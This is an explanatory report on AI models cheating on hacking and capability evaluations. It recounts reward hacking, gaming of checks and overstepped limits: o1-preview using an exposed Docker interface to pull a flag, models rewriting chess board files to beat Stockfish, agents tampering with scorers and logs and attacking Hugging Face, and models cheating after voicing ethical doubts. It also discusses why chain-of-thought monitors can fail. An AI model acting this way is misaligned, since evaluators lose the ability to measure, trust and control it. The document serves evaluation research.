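# Cheating on Cyber and Capture-the-Flag Evaluations by Exploiting the Test Infrastructure

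## What a capture-the-flag test is and what counts as cheating on it

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a hacking exercise in which the solver breaks into a computer system with deliberate security flaws and retrieves a secret string of characters, called the flag, as proof. Security specialists have long trained and competed on such tasks. AI companies and government institutes now also use them to measure how well large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can hack on their own. The results can inform decisions about whether to release a model.

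The measurement depends on the assumption that a model that submits the right flag has broken into the system the evaluator told it to attack. Since 2024, evaluators have found runs in which this was false. Some models looked for the flag in the software and machines that ran the test, and some attacked those machines to get it. In July 2026, AI agents (models that act through software tools) taking a hacking test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside inquiry into that incident.

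### One task from start to score

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of a typical test for its collection of 40 competition tasks. An invented task shows how the parts work together.

A capture-the-flag task might use a website where staff at a railway's lost-property office log in to look up umbrellas and suitcases. Only the administrator can open the record that contains the flag. The task's designer has put a flaw in the login page that lets an attacker in as administrator without the password. The website is the target, meaning the program or machine that the task permits the model to attack.

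The run begins with a prompt in which the evaluator states the goal, gives the website's network address, lists the available files and, in a well-written task, sets the rules. A language model produces only text, so a program takes the commands it writes and runs them in a container, an isolated software environment on a shared machine. In Cybench, this container runs Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and holds any files the solver is supposed to have. Here those files are a copy of the website's source code with a dummy flag in it. The real flag is in the target, which runs in a separate container that the model can reach only over the network. Zhang and colleagues use the same arrangement of dummy and real flags in their worked example.

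The model then works in a loop, writing a command, getting the output back from the surrounding program that runs it, and writing the next command. On the lost-property task, a competent model would read the source code, notice the mistake in the login page, test an attack on its own copy, and then send the working version to the real website. The website would return the administrator's record, which contains the flag, and the model would submit the flag. The scorer, a program that decides whether the run passed, compares the submission with the right answer and gives a 1 or a 0.

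Evaluators usually publish that single digit. They also keep a transcript of the model's actions, the outputs it received and, where available, its reasoning. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) collected 1,518 transcripts at the security firm dreadnode, with an average of about 111 messages per task.

### Where a shortcut can enter

Test infrastructure is everything that runs the test but is not the target: the host machine, the containers, the network, the servers that supply software, the scorer and the logs. The sandbox is the whole environment meant to keep a tested model away from other systems. Its parts need some access to one another for the test to work, and each can offer a way to the flag that does not go through the login page.

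Someone has to generate the flag and place it in the target, and they can leave a copy where the agent can read it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that agents had got the answer to one Cybench task from a configuration file they could open. In the lost-property task, the equivalent would be finding the real flag in the source code folder, which should contain only the dummy. If a flag never changes, people who have solved the task may also have published it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks built on real software vulnerabilities, avoids this problem by having each target environment generate its own flag.

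If the model's container can reach the internet, the model can look for a published walkthrough instead of solving the task. Cutting the connection would prevent this, but human hackers install tools and consult documentation as they work, and a model that could do neither would look weaker than it is. Under the policy in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, coding tests run fully offline, while hacking tests allow software installation and access to a list of approved websites. In some tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has given the model full internet access to match the conditions of a capable human attacker.

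When containers have no general internet access, a package server can supply their tools. The server may fetch this software from outside the sandbox, in which case it is connected to both the containers and the outside network. A flaw in the server can then provide a way out of the sandbox.

The host machine is exposed because both containers run on it and the software that starts and stops them controls both. If a configuration mistake lets the model reach that software, the model may be able to access the target's files without going through the login page.

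A model that can fool or alter the scorer does not need the website. Greenblatt reports that agents in the July 2026 runs spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats and also tried to tamper with logs.

### Unplanned attacks on the target

Models also surprise evaluators without attacking the test infrastructure. Suppose the lost-property website has a page for uploading photographs, and the model takes control of the site through a flaw that the designer left there by accident. The model has still hacked the system it had permission to hack, whereas a model that breaks into the host has gone outside that system.

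ExploitGym gives an idea of how often models capture flags through an unplanned attack. Each task names a vulnerability for the model to exploit. Wang and colleagues count a success only if the model captures the flag and an AI judge, reading the transcript, finds that the attack used the named vulnerability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted as successes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted. In the other captures, the model had usually found a more powerful flaw close to the intended one and switched to it. Less often, it concluded that the intended flaw was unusable and looked for new ones. Wang and colleagues exclude these flags from their main score but consider them an important sign of capability.

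Whether such a detour is acceptable depends on the rules of the task. In one of its benchmarks, CAISI found that models had knocked the target server offline with a generic flood of data when they were supposed to use a specific vulnerability. Under the revised prompt, any outcome achieved without that vulnerability counts as a failure, even though the server was a legitimate target. The lost-property prompt requires only the flag, so the photo-upload attack would be fair.

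### The definition of cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action that is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden by the rules, in order to reach the goal by a shortcut, workaround or other route that the task was not meant to permit. A model that contacts the wrong machine because of a mistyped address is not cheating, because it has gone out of scope without taking a shortcut. The photo-upload attack is not cheating either, because it stays in scope and breaks no rule, even though the route is unintended.

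This definition includes the purpose of reaching the goal but does not require an intent to deceive. AISI notes that, with or without that intent, the evaluation may overstate what the model can do, and a user may be misled where success is hard to check. Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, similarly argue that a measurement's validity depends on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, and that the model's own intent is a separate issue. A model's intent is also hard to establish. When AISI asked models about actions it had classed as cheating, they often acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, and AISI accepts that some may have genuinely misunderstood.

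Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the task is implemented, and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. This definition overlaps heavily with AISI's, but the two can classify the same behavior differently. A model that tries to break into the host and fails has cheated by AISI's definition but not by a strict reading of CAISI's, because it has not solved the task. CAISI reports such attempts separately, as unsuccessful cheating. A model that finds the answer online when no rule forbids it has cheated by CAISI's definition, but by AISI's only if the search was out of scope.

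The difference affects how to read published figures. In one part of the dreadnode study, models had web search and no instruction against looking up solutions. Kouremetis and colleagues judged that 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating, mostly by web search. This is good evidence that the scores were inflated, but weaker evidence that the models were willing to break rules, since nobody had told them not to look up solutions. When the prompt listed the prohibited actions and the penalty of automatic failure, the count fell to 11 of 185 passes. Those 11 are more troubling because the models had been given the rules.

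### Why the line is hard to draw

Breaking into a computer is the assignment on a CTF task, so an attempt to do so is not the clear warning sign it would be on most tasks, and honest and dishonest runs can contain the same commands. Kouremetis and colleagues give the example of a command that reads the file containing the flag. The command is legitimate as part of an attack sent to the target, because reading the flag is the point of the exercise, but it is an attempt to cheat when the model runs it in its own container. Their pattern-matching program could not reliably tell the two uses apart, so an AI judge looked at each match in context and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements.

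In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a simple keyword detector on the command that first brought up the flag. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of the flags that followed a demonstrated attack and 29.0% of those that did not, so it was close to useless for distinguishing them. To tell how a model got a flag, they had to reconstruct the order of its actions and the responses to them.

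Badly written rules make it harder to decide what counts as cheating. When CAISI reviewed its prompts, it found that it had never told models not to look up Cybench flags online. Another prompt banned looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable for a model to download the affected program's source code, as a human researcher often would.

How much a wrongly earned flag reveals about a model's ability depends on how the model got it. If a model takes the lost-property flag from the host, it is scored as if it had found a flaw in a login page, which it may be unable to do. In that sense the score overstates its ability. But the model has also broken into a system that nobody built as an exercise, which may be harder. A model that copied the flag from a public walkthrough has mainly shown that it can search the web.

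Milner and colleagues tried to measure what share of flags came from a real attack. Across four benchmarks, the share ranged from 62% to 87%. The rest did not necessarily come from cheating. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning, and human reviewers concluded that the model had worked it out there in 115 of them. The study relied on AI judges to identify the moment of attack, but security researchers who rechecked a sample mostly agreed with them.

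### Impossible tasks

A task is impossible if a fault in its design or set-up prevents anyone from solving it as intended. For example, the lost-property website might fail to start, or the designer might forget to put the flag in the administrator's record. A model that keeps trying then has only unintended routes left to try. AISI's starkest example of cheating came from a task that it had accidentally misconfigured in this way.

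Evaluators can guard against such faults. Zhang and colleagues include a solution script with every Cybench task and run it automatically to confirm that the task still works. They also check that each target server is up. But evaluators don't always have a solution to run. ExploitGym lacks known solutions for some tasks because working attacks on real software are so difficult to write, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of its vulnerabilities may not be exploitable.

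Researchers also make impossible tasks on purpose to measure cheating. NIST describes work at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that made unsolvable versions of common benchmarks. A model can pass these only by taking a shortcut, so a pass leaves little doubt that it cheated. The results are weaker evidence of how often a model would cheat when an honest solution is available.

### What a model's reasoning can show

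Many current models write out their reasoning before and between actions. This text, called the chain of thought, can resolve some of the ambiguity in the actions. If a model writes that the website is down, so it will look for the flag on the host, the evaluator knows what the next command was for.

The written reasoning may also be missing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes as it works, and AISI found that the model rarely wrote any for the specific action that counted as cheating.

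Chain-of-thought text may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the computation that produced the model's behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways this happens. A model can settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. It can need the extra computation that comes with writing, even though the words do not correspond to that computation. It can also carry information in word choices that a human reader would not notice. No single test detects all of these. The problem may be growing. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models.

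Even a visible chain of thought can mislead its reader. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of AI models another model's analysis of possible security flaws, along with that model's reasoning and the reference answer. The jury graded 42% of one model's analyses correctly, while always choosing the most common grade would have scored 53%. The experiment tested the jury on spotting technical errors, not cheating, but it is a reason for caution about any monitor (a model or program that reads transcripts and flags suspected cheating).

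What evaluators can conclude from a model's reasoning also depends on which version they see. Raw reasoning is the text the model wrote, but some developers release only a summary. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can omit hesitation and changes of mind, or add claims that the original does not support. In other cases, outsiders see no reasoning at all. Davies and Bearman say developers withhold raw reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it excluded both from that part of its analysis. For models like these, the lack of a published admission of cheating is not evidence that the model hid anything.

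With these limits in mind, three questions help to establish how much a model disclosed in any given case:

- Does the written reasoning mention the action?
- Does it recognise the action as out of bounds?
- Does the model admit the action afterwards, in its final answer or when someone asks?

The answers can differ within a single run. A model that takes the lost-property flag from the host might write down what it is about to do and show no awareness that the rules forbid it, or it might recall the rule and break it anyway. Kouremetis and colleagues recorded eight instances in which a model referred to the instruction against cheating and then cheated, seven of them under the strictest prompt.

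The model's self-report, its own account afterwards, is a separate piece of evidence. If the final answer contains only the flag, the model has omitted the break-in. If it claims to have exploited the login page, it has made a false statement. If it describes the break-in but insists this was permitted, it has disclosed the action without admitting that it was cheating. AISI often saw this last response, and found that models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time.

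## o1-preview and the misconfigured Docker host, 2024

The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), dated 12 September 2024, describes a run in which o1-preview captured a flag without attacking the target. A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. o1-preview was an early version of o1, which OpenAI trained to write out a chain of thought before answering.

OpenAI used CTF tasks to judge how much o1-preview could help a hacker. It chose more than a hundred tasks from high-school, college and professional competitions. The model had 12 attempts at each, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. The results contributed to the model's cybersecurity risk rating, which was low. Under its own rules, OpenAI could release a model only if that rating was medium or below once safety measures were in place.

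### What the model did

The task required the model to find a flaw in software running in a separate container and use it to get the flag. A bug in the test infrastructure stopped that container from starting, so the model had nothing to attack.

The model tried to connect to the target and failed. According to OpenAI, it suspected a fault in the system that translates machine names into network addresses, so it scanned the network for the target. Instead, it found that a misconfiguration let it reach the interface through which Docker, a widely used program for running containers, accepts commands from other programs. Docker managed the containers on a host that was itself a virtual machine, or simulated computer.

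The model used the Docker interface to list the containers on the host and found the broken target among them. It briefly tried to work out why the target had not started, but could not fix it. It then started a new copy of the target with a changed start-up command that printed the flag to the copy's log. The model read the log through the same interface and got the flag without exploiting the vulnerability that the task was about.

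Not all of this was cheating. Searching the network for an unresponsive target is ordinary behaviour in a hacking test. The model went out of scope when it started sending commands to Docker, since the host was not the target, but it first used that access to try to repair the target. If the repair had worked, the model would have faced the task as its designers intended. The last step was a shortcut to the flag, which meets both AISI's and CAISI's definitions of cheating. OpenAI does not give the wording of the prompt, so it is unclear whether anyone had told the model to leave the host alone.

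OpenAI calls this "reward hacking", which here means finding an easier way to reach the goal when a task is underspecified or when a bug should have made the task impossible. It says the reasoning skills of o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini made this more common. It gives no count but calls the Docker run one example, so there were presumably others.

Most of the solutions the two models found were also shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one task, the organisers wanted solvers to use an advanced Python programming technique, but a simple one was enough. This was an unplanned attack on a legitimate target, like the photo-upload attack on the lost-property website, and it is real evidence of the model's skill.

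### What OpenAI disclosed about the run

OpenAI identifies the model in this run as o1-preview "pre-mitigation", a version it kept for research and did not release to the public. This version went through a different final stage of training, without the additional safety training given to the release candidates. The final safety-trained version scored about as well on CTF tasks, so it could probably have carried out the same steps, but OpenAI reports nothing that shows whether it would have done so. OpenAI also doesn't say what the pre-mitigation model did in its other attempts at the same task.

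The text of the card quotes none of the model's reasoning from the run. OpenAI describes the events in two paragraphs and a figure, whose caption lists five steps from the failed connection to the flag in the log. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does quote chains of thought, including one in which the model notes that it cannot retrieve real web addresses before giving a user invented links to brownie recipes. For the Docker run, OpenAI says only that the model "suspected" a network fault, which it could have taken from the model's written reasoning or inferred from the commands. The text therefore doesn't show whether the model wrote down its plan for the new container, recognised the host as out of bounds, or mentioned any of this when it submitted the flag.

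OpenAI does not say how it noticed the run. It had used GPT-4o to build a monitor that checked o1-preview's reasoning and answers for attempts to deceive users. But OpenAI describes running it on about 100,000 artificial ChatGPT prompts, not on hacking tests.

A more likely explanation, though only an inference, is that a person read the transcripts. For a different set of tests in the card, OpenAI says it manually inspected every passing run and found that the models had left major parts of the tasks undone. It also compared at least one CTF solution with public solution guides, which suggests that someone was checking how the models got their flags. Anyone who compared the two records would also have noticed a flag from a target that had never started.

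OpenAI also does not say whether it excluded this flag from the score. It reports the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts, so one run like this could turn a failed task into a solved one. OpenAI says it repeated attempts spoiled by system failures on a separate coding test, but it mentions no such rule for the CTF tasks. A single false pass would matter little on an easy set of tasks but could matter more on the professional set, where the final version of o1-preview solved only 7.3%.

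### Troubleshooting or power seeking

OpenAI describes the behaviour as harmless troubleshooting of a kind it expects from its models, but adds that the run also shows signs of "instrumental convergence and power seeking". The first of these terms refers to a predicted tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources or access, because these help with almost any goal. In OpenAI's account, once the model could not get the flag in the normal way, it acquired access to the Docker host and used that access to get the flag by an unexpected route.

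The order of events supports the troubleshooting description. The model looked for the target, found that it was broken and tried to fix it before doing anything else. OpenAI also wanted to measure the skills involved. In another test described in the same system card, OpenAI deliberately gave models control of Docker and asked them to set up a container.

But in that test the models had permission. An administrator asked to fix a server normally has the right to be on the machine, and would be expected to report the problem if they couldn't fix it. The model in the CTF run had not been given access to the host. The middle of its run can fairly be called troubleshooting, but the term is a poor fit for the final step, in which the model repaired nothing and got the answer out of a system that was still broken.

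The power-seeking description is also somewhat overstated. The model came across the interface while looking for its target, and OpenAI does not report that it tried to keep the access or use it for anything except this flag. A single run with a single goal cannot show that systems with many different goals converge on gathering resources. It shows only that the model used access nobody had meant to give it when the permitted route was closed. Because this happened in an ordinary capability test that was not designed to provoke such behaviour, the example is more informative than a staged one would be.

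OpenAI's two descriptions are compatible, since the first is mainly about harm and the second about the pattern of behaviour. A model could follow the same pattern on a system where the consequences would be harmful.

### Whether it was an escape

The science news site ZME Science went further, reporting that the model had shown an unexpected ability to break out of its virtual machine. The site accepted that this breakout was benign, but took it as a sign that such models will try to escape confinement whenever that seems useful for a task.

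The interface belonged to the virtual machine that hosted the containers, so the boundary that failed was the one between the containers and their host. OpenAI does not report that the model got from there to the physical computer underneath or to any outside network, and its account therefore does not support the claim that the model escaped the virtual machine. "Escape" is a defensible word for leaving the container, because the model gained control over software outside it. But the model did not have to defeat the isolation with an attack of its own, since the misconfiguration had left the interface within reach.

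The general conclusion is also too strong. One run by an unreleased version shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it will. ZME Science itself said it was unclear whether the event was isolated.

OpenAI addressed the security concern in the card, saying that its test infrastructure does not rely for security on the separation between container and host or on the boundary of the virtual machine, and that it "remained secure as it was designed to". This means OpenAI had planned for a model getting past either barrier and had other protection in place. Nothing in the published account contradicts this claim, but outsiders cannot verify it because OpenAI does not say what the other protection was.

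OpenAI's security may well have held, but the claim concerns only the danger to other systems. The test result did depend on the boundary between container and host. Once the model had crossed that boundary, the flag was no evidence that it could hack the target.

### The December 2024 follow-up

In the system card for the full o1 model, issued on 5 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that with o1 it "did not observe the reward hacking" it had seen with o1-preview on its cybersecurity tasks. This is mildly reassuring, because OpenAI would probably have seen some sign if o1 had regularly targeted the test infrastructure in easily spotted ways. Several things make it hard to conclude more than that.

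The comparison may involve two different models. The Docker run used a version of o1-preview without the final safety training. In the December card, "o1" means the safety-trained version unless OpenAI states otherwise, and it doesn't do so in the sentence about reward hacking, so that sentence presumably refers to the safety-trained version. The difference could therefore be due to safety training, other changes between the models, or chance.

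OpenAI had also changed how it ran the tests. It says the new results differ "slightly" from the September ones because of an updated method, but some differences are large. The final version of o1-preview scored 0% on the college tasks and 7.3% on the professional ones in the September card, but 25% and 16% in the December card. The college set is much smaller, so a few tasks can change its percentage a lot. OpenAI does not explain what it changed. If it repaired the faulty target and closed the interface, o1 never had the same opportunity.

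The number of opportunities matters more here than the number of runs. If a behaviour never appears in 1,200 independent attempts (100 tasks with 12 attempts each), one can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 400. But a model can only do what o1-preview did when its target is broken and the host is exposed. If just 10 attempts met those conditions, the rate under them could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level. If none did, the result is not evidence of what o1 would do. OpenAI does not report how many attempts met either condition or how it searched the transcripts.

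In a note added to the web version of the card on 19 December, OpenAI (2024) explained that it had run these evaluations on a near-final version of o1. Later changes had improved the model's formatting and its ability to follow instructions, but OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied. The commentator Zvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, called the cybersecurity findings "a completely obsolete result that tells us nothing". That goes too far, since the underlying model was the same, but the change in its ability to follow instructions plausibly affects whether it stays within the rules of a task.

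The December statement is also limited to cybersecurity tasks. In the same card, OpenAI reports tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. When the prompt strongly pushed o1 towards a goal that conflicted with the user's, the model secretly altered data to serve that goal in 19% of cases. Without the push, it did so in 6%. These situations were staged, unlike the Docker run, but they are a reason not to take the December statement as evidence that o1 generally kept to what it was allowed to do. The problem also recurred in OpenAI's hacking tests. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym runs that, according to METR (2026), began on 7 July 2026.

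OpenAI could have checked this more directly by giving o1 the same broken task on a copy of the misconfigured host, enough times to estimate a rate. It does not report doing this for o1 or for the released version of o1-preview.

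## Chess against Stockfish: models that edited the game, 2025

The Docker run helped prompt an experiment that used many more runs to measure how often models take such shortcuts. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (February 2025), Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish told language models to win at chess against a program the models had almost no chance of beating, and counted how often each model tampered with the game. Specification gaming means meeting the literal wording of a goal in a way its author did not intend.

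The four researchers worked at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents. Palisade says it expected reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, to pursue goals more relentlessly than earlier models and to get around obstacles even when people would rather they didn't. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt problems and strengthens whatever behavior leads to success.

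### The set-up

The models played against Stockfish, a free chess program that is far better than any human or any of the models in the study. According to Fortune (2025), the models played Black and entered their moves through a shell, an interface for typing commands to a computer. Shell commands can also read and change files, so the models could reach the files that stored and ran the game.

Palisade told the model in the central line of the prompt that its task was to win against a powerful chess engine, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish*. Palisade set no rule about how to win.

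The program that connected the model to the shell took it through a repeating cycle. Gerson and Aditya, who later adapted the test, describe four steps: the model updated its notes, revised its overall plan, picked a next goal and wrote commands. The model also had a text box for thinking before its next move. Palisade called this a scratchpad, and the researchers could read it.

### What the models did to the game

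In the best-known run, o1-preview was losing and rewrote the file that recorded where each piece stood, giving itself a dominant position. Stockfish then resigned, because it concedes when its position is bad enough. In other runs, models overwrote the game's program or replaced the opponent.

Some models ran Stockfish themselves to choose their moves instead of editing the board. Every move in such a game is legal, as it is when a human player consults a chess program on a hidden phone.

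These methods leave different evidence. A game won by editing the board is likely to end abruptly, which would make anyone reading the result suspicious. A game played with moves taken from a chess engine can look normal throughout, and only the shell commands reveal the cheating. Palisade had complete transcripts and was looking for tampering from the start, so it was much more likely to notice cheating than an evaluator who checks only the result. It counted attempts separately from successes.

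### How often each model tampered

TIME, which had early access to the study, reports that Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models between 10 January and 13 February 2025. TIME gives the following figures for runs without a hint.

| Model | Tried to tamper | Won by tampering |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 37% | 6% |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 11% | 0% |
| o1 and o3-mini (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% |
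| GPT-4o (OpenAI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 0% | 0% |

Roughly one in six of o1-preview's attempts worked. R1's attempts all failed, but Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, told TIME that the test probably underestimated R1. The model had just become very popular, its service was unstable, and the researchers could not give it as much time to think as they gave o1-preview.

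The results only partly fit Palisade's hypothesis. Both models that tampered without a hint were reasoning models, but o1, o3-mini and QwQ are also reasoning models and did not tamper without one. Training a model to reason may make tampering more likely, but it was not enough by itself to cause it.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to tamper with the game after a hint. The Decoder writes that researchers had to suggest hacking specifically, whereas *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the hint as a statement that normal play would not succeed. That would be a weaker hint, since the model would have to think of tampering itself. Sportsermon, a minor website, reports that when Palisade described Stockfish as exceptionally strong and immune to confusion, both models went from almost never cheating to cheating in more than two-thirds of runs. The exact share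 should be treated with some caution, but a jump of that size would mean that a low cheating rate under one prompt is a poor guide to the rate under another.

Sportsermon also reports that Palisade asked several models to describe how they would beat a chess engine. The answers included altering the game's program and running another copy of Stockfish. At least some models could name these tricks when asked, so the low rates may not be due to a failure to think of them.

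### Why the figures changed

Palisade's first announcement gave a higher rate of hacking than the February paper. The Decoder reported that o1-preview had hacked the game in all five test runs. If the true rate had been 37%, the chance of five out of five would have been less than 1%, so something had probably changed.

Volkov told TIME that preliminary tests had shown higher rates for o1-preview, but that the researchers left those results out of the final study because the rates later dropped. He thought OpenAI might have tightened the model's guardrails in the meantime, and might have tightened them further for o1 and o3-mini. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, asked readers to treat the numbers as approximate, since developers often alter their models without telling users. Anyone who repeated the test a month later might have been testing a different model under the same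 name.

The zero for o1 is consistent with OpenAI's December 2024 statement that it had seen no reward hacking by o1 on its cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI may have blocked this narrow kind of trick or made the model less inclined to cheat in general, but the result isn't enough to tell which.

If it was a general improvement, it did not last. Palisade later repeated the experiment with o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, and reported finding "a larger effect size", but did not give the rate in that statement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* lists o3 alongside o1-preview and R1 among the models that tampered. In a later summary, Palisade wrote that "OpenAI's o1 model" hacked the game, but in the February results the model that did so was o1-preview, and the full o1 never did.

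### What o1-preview wrote first

Before o1-preview edited the board in the run described above, it wrote in its scratchpad that it needed to change its approach completely. It then repeated the wording of its task and noted that the task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

This is more than OpenAI published about the Docker run. The model distinguished a win from a fair win, so it had identified the ordinary reading of the task when it chose the other one. It treated the wording as permission and did not describe itself as breaking a rule. TIME does not report how the model described its victory afterwards.

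The scratchpad also contained only part of the model's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1-preview's raw chain of thought from users, so Palisade could read only what the model wrote for the surrounding program. The hidden text, which nobody outside OpenAI could check, might have shown whether the model took the game for a puzzle, suspected a test, or had considered and dismissed the rules of chess.

### Whether this was cheating

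In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, who says "it's anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it uses the moves available to it, which here included rewriting the board. López adds that if Palisade had told the models to follow the rules and they had still broken them, the result would show an alignment problem, meaning a failure to act on the values their creators set. López also treats the story as a claim that AI had become conscious, but neither Palisade nor TIME made that claim.

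Bergstrom's objection has some merit, because editing a game file is normal in some settings. A programmer checking that Stockfish resigns properly might set up a lost position in much the same way.

The models knew the rules of chess, and most of them played on and lost under the same instructions, so it was possible to read the task as an ordinary chess match. Other readings may also have been reasonable, because a model can know the rules of chess without knowing whether it is in a chess match or in a puzzle that happens to contain a chess program.

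Under AISI's definition, whether this was cheating depends on whether the game files were out of scope, which Palisade's prompt did not specify. It is easier to call it cheating under CAISI's definition, at least if the game is a test of chess, because winning by editing the board is not evidence of chess skill. Since the prompt did not forbid editing the files, the result is only weak evidence that the models are willing to break rules. The same is true of the runs in which Kouremetis and colleagues did not forbid looking up solutions. Results from their stricter prompts suggest that an explicit ban would have made the behaviour less frequent but not eliminated it.

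The set-up may also have steered the models towards tampering. The files were unprotected, and Palisade's instructions encouraged the model to look around before it played. Palisade's researchers thought the word "powerful" might have been enough to trigger o1-preview's tampering. Gerson and Aditya point out that the game's program openly called Stockfish, so any model that read it would learn how strong the opponent was. They also found that small changes in wording, such as asking a model to read the program instead of its help text, affected whether it learned enough to exploit the game.

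Palisade also tried milder prompts, including one that dropped the invitation to look around, and o3 still cheated, so that phrase alone did not produce the whole effect. The percentages still can't be assumed to hold in other set-ups. Palisade has since acknowledged that behavioural tests of this kind mostly produce "existence proofs", demonstrations that a model can behave in some way under some conditions.

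Nothing in the chess game was broken, but the models also had no realistic way to win honestly. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* identifies this as the main difference from its own experiment, where models do not have to choose between honesty and reaching the goal.

### Adding an honest way to win

Gerson and Aditya addressed several of these problems in a two-week project, published in January 2026, that tested GPT-5, o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They removed Palisade's four-step cycle, hid the opponent's code and added a second game, a larger version of tic-tac-toe. They also gave the models a legitimate form of help, a hint they could buy that revealed the best move. Models earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 point for a loss or draw.

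Gerson and Aditya varied the number of points charged for a hint to see how a model chooses between buying one and cheating. A model that buys a hint for 7 points and wins still finishes with 3, but at 11 points it finishes with −1, the same as if it had lost. For each amount, they ran 20 games and divided the number of runs in which the model bought a hint by the number in which it either bought one or tried to cheat.

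All three models bought fewer hints and cheated more as the price of hints rose. Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to cheat in both games and GPT-5 the least. Desperation is part of the explanation, because the models often took the honest option of buying a hint when it was cheap. It isn't the full explanation, because some runs ended in cheating even when the model could afford a hint. Pure point-seeking doesn't explain the results either, because cheating cost nothing and a model that cared only about points would have had no reason to pay for a hint.

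When Gerson and Aditya removed the hint in tic-tac-toe, each model cheated either almost never or almost always. A single cheating rate from a game with no honest alternative, like Palisade's, can therefore hide differences between models that appear when an honest alternative exists.

They also tested whether a model cheats more when it believes the task is hard. Both o3 and GPT-5 cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one. Simply telling o3 that it had lost made little difference, and telling GPT-5 the same had a weaker effect than letting it play. This is a reason to doubt that a word like "powerful" affects every model the same way.

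Gerson and Aditya started from a point where GPT-5 had just lost the practice game and ran the rest of the game 200 times. GPT-5 cheated in 43 of those runs. They print ten cases in which it expressed ethical concerns in its reasoning and then cheated anyway. In one, it considered altering the board and remarked that this felt like cheating even though the instructions did not directly forbid it. So at least sometimes, the model did not mistake the trick for an accepted part of the game. However, the printed texts are OpenAI's summaries of the model's reasoning, not the raw reasoning.

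### Models of 2026

The evidence on newer models playing chess is thin. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, a small pilot from September 2026, gave GPT-6 Astra a chess game in which it could access the opponent's engine. The model used the engine to choose its moves in 3 of 10 runs. In another 10 runs, the prompt included a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that did not mention chess engines. The model never used the engine in those runs and lost every game.

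If the agreement had no effect, all three cheating runs would still fall in the first group about one time in ten, so the difference could easily be luck. echohive says the pilot does not prove a causal effect. It also cites a published study with a different set-up in which 18 of 20 agents used the opponent's engine, another sign that these rates depend heavily on the details of the test.

CheatBench, a broader test from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, includes games among its ten categories of task but does not repeat Palisade's experiment. Its designers plant a shortcut to a ready-made answer in each task and do not expressly forbid the model to use it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that rates of attempted cheating ranged from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in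 only 5% of certain game tasks but in 100% of knowledge-work tasks, such as writing reports.

Bergstrom's objection also applies to CheatBench, because nobody had banned the shortcuts. In one case, though, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote that it would be wrong to look at or copy another agent's protein designs, then opened the file containing them with its next command. It had found the file after failing seven times to design a protein itself.

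## METR's software tasks: o3 in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests how much work AI models can do on their own, came across cheating while measuring their abilities, whereas Palisade had designed its chess game to see whether models would tamper with it. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described how OpenAI's o3 and other recent models had raised their scores by exploiting the scorer or the set-up of the task. A year later, METR tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found so much cheating that it could not reliably estimate the model's ability.

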